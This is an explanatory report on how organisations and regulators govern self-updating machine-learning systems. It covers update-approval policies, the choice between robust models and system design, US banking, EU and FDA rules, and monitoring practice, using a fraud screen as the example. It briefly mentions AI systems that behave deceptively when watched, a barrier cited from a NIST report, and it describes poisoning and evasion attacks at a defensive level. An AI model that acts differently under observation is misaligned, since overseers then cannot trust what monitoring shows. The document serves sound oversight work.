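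Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", and it can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the previous one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem for medical software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most five points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

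In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Every two consecutive updates therefore made both measures 1.25 points worse. In another, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved model under five policies.

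| Policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved models (BAC) | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| The same, with credit for clear improvements (BABR) | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the previous model allowed the steady decline. Comparing updates only with the first model prevented that decline but let the software lose later gains, because a model could get much worse and still be better than the original. The two policies that used all approved models did well in both simulations.

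BAC, short for "bad approval count", also limits errors from repeated testing. A bad approval is the approval of a model that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window below a set level, 0.2 in the simulations. Each test uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Under BABR, the developer can earn extra allowance with a model that is clearly better than the previous benchmark. Approvals alone don't earn any, because a developer could collect them by switching back and forth between two similar models.

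Feng and colleagues conclude that these policies prevent bio-creep without greatly reducing the approval of good updates. This is true of the models' final performance, but less so of how long patients wait for improvements. When the developer kept retraining one model on a growing dataset, final sensitivity was about 95 percent under BAC and 96 percent when every update was approved. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5 percent and 92.2 percent, respectively.

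The guarantees require the ranking of the models to stay fairly constant, which is a greater weakness for adaptive systems. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, BAC approved models that looked better only temporarily. Their average sensitivity was 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for the first model left unchanged. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review a system thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

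Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, developed a method for changing data. It runs many approval policies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those with lower losses so far. It can also abstain from a prediction at a fixed cost δ, for example by leaving the decision to a doctor. The average loss then stays below

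δ + ε,

where ε is a margin chosen in advance. This holds even if the developer proposes bad models, provided that the data change only gradually and that each period supplies a representative sample with correct labels.

The fraud screen doesn't meet the condition on labels, and the guarantee would be weak even if it did. Normal errors cost the company €6,500 per 100,000 payments, or 6.5 cents per payment. If asking a cardholder to confirm a payment costs 50 cents, the guarantee allows an average loss almost eight times the normal one. The method is more useful where abstaining costs little compared with an ordinary error.

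A simpler precaution for the fraud screen is to compare every candidate with both the current model and the best model approved so far, using the same recent payments. One week of labels contains about 1,400 frauds, so a detection rate of 75 percent has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Testing the models on the same frauds reduces this uncertainty, but a gate that uses one week of data could still easily miss a one-point loss. Comparing models over several months would make such a loss easier to detect.

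### System design or robust models?

A robust model is hard for an attacker to fool. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should first improve the system around the model. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as standard training, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

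Their break-even calculation assumes that every attack on a normal model succeeds, while a robust model is wrong equally often on attacks and ordinary inputs. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all errors cost the same, the two models' error rates are

normal: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA,
robust: 1 − A + z.

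The robust model is better only if z is smaller than pA. If the standard model is 95 percent accurate and attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate, before counting the extra training cost.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the limit becomes

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp).

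If a successful fraud costs €100 and an ordinary error costs €5, k is 20 and the limit is 16 percentage points. A robust model with an accuracy of 79 percent would then break even. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that costs can differ by orders of magnitude and that this can justify a robust model.

They also rate attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows. Inversion here means extracting the training data or copying the model.

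| Attack | Little knowledge | Some knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

These remedies for poisoning and evasion mostly change the system instead of the model. Against poisoning, a company can cryptographically sign each example with its label, which exposes later tampering, and return to older data if necessary. Against evasion, it can require users to register, retrain often enough that attacks go out of date, and carefully check a random sample of predictions. The sample also gives an estimate of how common attacks are.

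Raff and colleagues apply these ideas to eight cases. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million with false invoices. In-person registration and a cryptographic key would have made this much harder, however good or bad the face model was. In another case, researchers built a copy of a company's spam filter and used it to evade the original, but other parts of the email defense still worked. The antivirus product Cylance did need a more robust model, because anyone could buy the product and study how to get around it.

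The strongest objection is that the low rating for poisoning rests on weak evidence. Raff and colleagues say that the values in their grid reflect their own judgment. They also left out attacks that didn't use machine learning, including the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Yet an attacker may be able to poison an adaptive system using only false disputes or misleading messages. Signatures don't prevent this, because a false dispute is false before the company signs it.

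The paper also makes an exception for banks and other financial institutions, which face constant attacks because the rewards are high, so its general advice against robust models doesn't cover the fraud screen. Starting with system design still makes sense there. Tay learned from live Twitter data and went back into use without human approval, and Raff and colleagues argue that reviewing the data and each update would have reduced the risk considerably. Update gates and rollback also protect against software faults and bad retraining, which a robust model doesn't do. A payment company should therefore build those controls first, then test whether a more robust model reduces its remaining fraud losses by more than the model costs.

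## What regulators require and what organisations do

Several regulators have written rules or guidance that apply to adaptive analytics systems. They can be compared by whether they address drift, manipulation and context change, and whether they name who must act. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) applies to models at US banks. The EU's AI Act applies to AI in uses that lawmakers consider high-risk, such as credit scoring. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that contain AI.

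| | US banking guidance | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Ongoing monitoring | Consistent accuracy and monitoring after sale | Monitoring plans, still in draft |
| Manipulation | Not mentioned | Poisoning and evasion named | Cybersecurity checks on planned changes |
| Context change | Extra analysis before a new use | New assessment if the intended purpose changes | New review if the manufacturer makes an unplanned change |
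| Who must act | People the bank chooses | Mainly the provider | The manufacturer |
| Binding | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Approved change plans are, guidance is not |

The card-fraud screen falls largely outside all three. The payment company is not a bank. However, under SR 26-2, a bank that bought the company's screen should validate and monitor it as it would its own models. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The Act would apply to the lender described earlier, which predicts defaults from income and debts.

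### US banking guidance

On April 17, 2026, three bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A fraud score meets this definition, but a simple fallback rule, such as a limit on payment size, does not.

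Ongoing monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected after possible changes in products, activities, clients, market conditions or the relevance of its data. This covers drift and some context changes. If a model no longer performs well, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model, or correct its output. The agencies set no schedule. How often a bank monitors a model depends on the type of model, whether new data are available and how much the bank relies on the model.

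Banks normally validate a model before its first use, and the timing of later validations depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The agencies do not discuss models that retrain themselves, so a bank has to decide whether each weekly version counts as a new model. If validation takes a month, fully validating 52 versions a year would be impractical. The bank could instead validate the retraining procedure and its update gate, then run every version through the gate, which the guidance does not rule out. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it adds controls, such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. That would help a bank respond to a sudden new fraud method.

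The guidance addresses changes in a model's use better than a drift monitor can. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies warn that an accurate model can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it. They recommend analyzing the new use and reviewing existing controls before a bank extends a model to a new purpose. In the earlier example, this analysis would have shown that the 4.8 percent cutoff used to decline payments is far too low for closing accounts. But the analysis happens only if the department that wants the score tells the model reviewers.

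The agencies' guidance lists poor input data as a source of risk but does not mention deliberate manipulation. A bank that followed only this guidance might see recorded fraud rise because of false disputes, conclude that its model had deteriorated, and rebuild the model using those disputes as data.

The agencies recommend that banks name the people responsible for each stage, from development to monitoring. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the organization to get a model changed. These principles are sensible for a system that retrains weekly, but the bank decides how to apply them.

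The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models.

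The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies' stated reason is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". This reason is open to criticism because fast change makes monitoring more necessary. The exclusion also means that if a language model summarizes a customer's messages and an ordinary fraud model uses the summary as an input, the guidance covers only the fraud model. An unreviewed change in the language model could then cause drift in the fraud model.

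Most of SR 26-2 is not detailed, and its advice to test a model, learn its limits and monitor it would apply just as well to a language model. The case for waiting is stronger for detailed rules, which can become outdated within a year when the technology is new. The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for the tools the guidance leaves out. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

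### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. *Article 15* sets the technical requirements for high-risk systems, which must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

Article 15 does not mention drift by name. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers often treat shifts in input data, such as those that occur when a hospital upgrades its X-ray machine, as a matter of non-adversarial robustness. A credit model that became much less accurate after a recession would probably fail the requirement for consistent performance. It is unclear how large a decline the law tolerates, because Article 15 contains no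 numbers and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The article does address feedback loops. The provider of a system that keeps learning must limit, as far as it can, the chance that biased outputs enter the data the system uses later. The lender has such a loop because it learns only from the applicants it accepts. It could weaken the loop by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. The duty is harder to apply when predictions cause the outcomes they predict, because comparing the two then reveals no bias.

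Of the three sets of rules, Article 15 addresses manipulation most explicitly. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data, pretrained components and inputs. The general duty, however, concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. An applicant who splits one debt between two accounts to get a better score is using the normal application process and giving true information, so this duty probably does not apply. The resulting loss of accuracy could still breach the accuracy requirement.

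*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, following a written plan to collect and analyze performance data throughout each system's lifetime. *Recital 155*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. In practice, providers may not have data on outcomes. A company that sells a credit model to banks, for example, needs the banks' repayment records to measure the model's accuracy. Article 72 mentions data from the organizations that use a system but does not itself oblige them to supply it.

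#### Changes planned in advance

A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must be reassessed after any "substantial modification". Applied strictly, this rule could make frequent retraining impossible, so *Article 43* of the Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

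The lender cannot know in advance what its model will learn from next year's loans. It can specify the procedure and the limits, for example:

1. Retrain every month on the last three years of loans, with the same inputs.
2. Test each candidate on the latest loans with known outcomes.
3. Release it only if its accuracy stays within a stated range.

In effect, this makes an update gate a legal document. Adding a new data source, such as customers' shopping records, would fall outside the plan and could require a new assessment. The same applies if a model trained on false data passed the test but its accuracy then fell below the range. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system whose intended purpose changes should count as a new system. An example would be a fraud score that a bank starts using to decide who gets credit.

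The reassessment may be less demanding than it sounds, because for credit scoring and most other listed uses, providers assess their own systems without an outside body. The rule's main effect would then be to make the lender write down its limits before it knows the results, which makes them harder to loosen later.

#### Postponed dates

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could leave credit providers as little as three months to use them before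 the duties apply.

The Act will apply to a system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the lender puts its model into service in October 2027 and retrains it every month, it will be using the 36th retrained version three years later. The lender would still be exempt if retraining with the same inputs and method does not count as a significant design change, which seems the more natural reading. This is a serious gap for adaptive systems, because their behavior can change a great deal without any change in design.

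### US medical devices

A manufacturer that changes an approved medical device often needs the FDA to review the change. This works for devices that rarely change, but it would make regular retraining slow and expensive. The FDA (2024) says one of the greatest potential benefits of machine learning is the ability to improve through repeated changes, including by learning from real-world data. To allow for such changes, it reviews a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the legal basis for these plans to a law that Congress passed in 2022.

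A plan works roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer lists the updates it expects to make.
2. For each one, it specifies the data, the tests and the performance that the new version must reach, along with labelling, cybersecurity and monitoring.
3. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
4. The manufacturer makes the planned updates without a new application, provided that the device remains safe and effective.

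The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses in its summary of the FDA's final August 2025 guidance that companies must make the changes exactly as planned. Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain a sepsis model once a year on recent patients, and to release the new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one. It could then make that update each year without a new application. It would need one if it also wanted the model to read doctors' notes, unless the plan already included that change.

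The plan resembles the EU's exception, and both depend on how well the manufacturer chooses its tests. A plan that compared each version of the sepsis model only with the previous one could allow the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

A plan also covers only what the manufacturer does. If a hospital starts using a bedside warning score to decide who gets an intensive-care bed, the software stays the same and the manufacturer may never hear of it.

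Most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Researchers at Washington University called this a missed opportunity. A device without a plan can still be safe, since its manufacturer may leave the model fixed, but it still needs monitoring.

The FDA's position on monitoring is less settled. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency warned that performance may degrade over time and wrote that manufacturers should generally have a monitoring plan, as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. According to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, such plans would describe how the manufacturer detects changes in performance, looks for causes such as shifts in the inputs,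 and delivers corrections. This would link detection to diagnosis and response, a link that SR 26-2 mostly leaves to the bank.

The draft is still not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. The FDA has also been asking for basic information about monitoring. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes a request for comments on six topics, including performance metrics, data sources, and what should trigger a response. In August, an FDA (2026) discussion paper on generative AI devices again asked about monitoring after sale. Because the FDA is still asking what should trigger a response, it is probably not close to enforcing a requirement on this.

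The FDA is paying for independent monitoring of how AI devices perform in real use. More than 1,600 authorized AI devices are on the market. ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, announced the contract on December 3. Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will analyze 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028. Manufacturers often lack outcome data from many hospitals collected by someone who doesn't sell the device, and the project could still provide it.

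Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised hospitals that buy such devices to decide how they would notice a failure and who has the authority to take a device out of service. This advice fills a gap in the FDA's approach, which is mostly about the manufacturer, because someone at the hospital has to be able to switch off a model that fails during a night shift.

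### What practitioners find difficult

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues describes where organizations have trouble monitoring deployed AI. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into six kinds of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | In the fraud screen |
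|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of fraud caught |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Payments scored in time |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for people? | Whether analysts understand the alerts |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Signs of false disputes |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Records of validation |
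| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people broadly? | Whether some groups lose access to card payments |

Drift belongs mainly under functionality and manipulation under security, but context change has no category of its own. A new use of the fraud score might be a matter of functionality, human factors or compliance, depending on what goes wrong. If an organisation gave each category to a separate team, nobody could end up watching for new uses. A simpler form of this problem, raised in one workshop comment, is that employers often don't know which AI systems their staff use, including on personal devices.

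Participants and papers described several difficulties with functionality. Drift is hard to detect, and one participant asked how to tell when a model has become stale. True outcomes are often late, expensive or unavailable. Organizations need a baseline for normal performance and a threshold for how far the system may depart from it before someone acts, but participants were unsure how to set either. Another participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring. This matters for any system that retrains after an alarm, because each retraining changes what counts as normal.

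Planning for what to do after an alarm was also weak. One participant said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. A bank could therefore follow SR 26-2's advice to monitor its models, and buy a good detector, without having decided whether an alarm should lead to retraining, a rollback or an investigation.

Some of the obstacles participants mentioned were organizational, including the cost of monitoring, a shortage of qualified staff and a lack of incentives to report incidents. Participants also doubted whether outsiders can trust monitoring that companies do for their own compliance. This doubt is relevant to the EU's rules, under which credit providers will both assess and monitor their own systems.

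The list of barriers omits poisoned training data and false feedback. The only barrier that Rao and colleagues assign specifically to security monitoring is AI systems that behave deceptively when they are being watched. One reason may be that the report is mainly about generative AI, where deceptive behavior is a prominent concern. A fraud team would have to add poisoning and false feedback itself.

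The report records the views of workshop participants and authors; it does not measure how common any problem is. Its counts of comments and papers depend on who attended, what the organizers asked and which papers the reviewers found. Security made up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop comments, while human factors made up a smaller share. That could mean that researchers neglect human factors, as Rao and colleagues suggest, or that the workshops attracted people with a particular interest in them.

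### Research compared with practice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 formal research works and 36 works of "gray" literature, such as blogs and company white papers. It found that methods for monitoring technical matters, such as performance and drift, were more mature than methods for monitoring responsible use, including fairness. The two kinds of literature differed in their goals and in what they monitored, and the challenges practitioners face often received little attention. The review also found few tools that were both automated and easy to adapt to a particular system.

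*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, published in November 2026 by largely the same team, focuses on systems in live use and covers 94 sources, 57 of them gray literature. The tools it describes largely automate observing a system, detecting problems and reporting them. People still do much of the work of setting up the monitors, investigating alarms and deciding how to respond.

The two reviews seem to disagree about automation, but comparing them can't establish whether it increased between the two, because the later one draws much more heavily on gray literature, where vendors describe their own products, and covers only monitoring in production. The division of labor it describes still matches the NIST workshops, where participants could buy tools that raise alarms but were unsure what to do after an alarm.

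The later review also found that most monitoring concentrates on the step where the model turns prepared inputs into a prediction. None of the 94 sources covers a whole system, from incoming data to the decisions that people base on the output. In the fraud screen, a typical tool might report an unusual number of high scores but not that a merchant had begun to send amounts in cents. It would be even less likely to report that another department had started using the scores. A company has to connect these parts itself, for example with a register of assumptions.

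The evidence that monitoring works is thin. Of the 94 sources, 78 present a method or tool, and they evaluated it as follows.

| Evaluation | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 | 58% |
| Offline or controlled tests | 24 | 31% |
| Live production | 9 | 12% |

At the NIST workshops, a participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Going by these figures, public assessments in live use are rare. A vendor may have tested its product privately, and a blog post may never have been meant as a study, so the missing evaluations don't prove that the tools fail. But a buyer can't tell from the published material whether a tool works. Offline tests are a limited substitute because they usually start from complete outcomes and a known change, whereas a fraud team gets outcomes late and doesn't know whether anything has changed.

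A payment company should therefore test a monitoring tool on its own records before buying it. It could replay last year's payments, release each outcome only on the day it arrived, and insert a few artificial faults: a merchant that sends amounts in cents, a wave of gift-card fraud and a series of false disputes. The company could then measure how many faults the tool detects, how long it takes to detect them and how many false alarms it raises. The exercise would also test the staff if those on duty had to decide after each alarm whether to retrain the model, restore an earlier one or wait.
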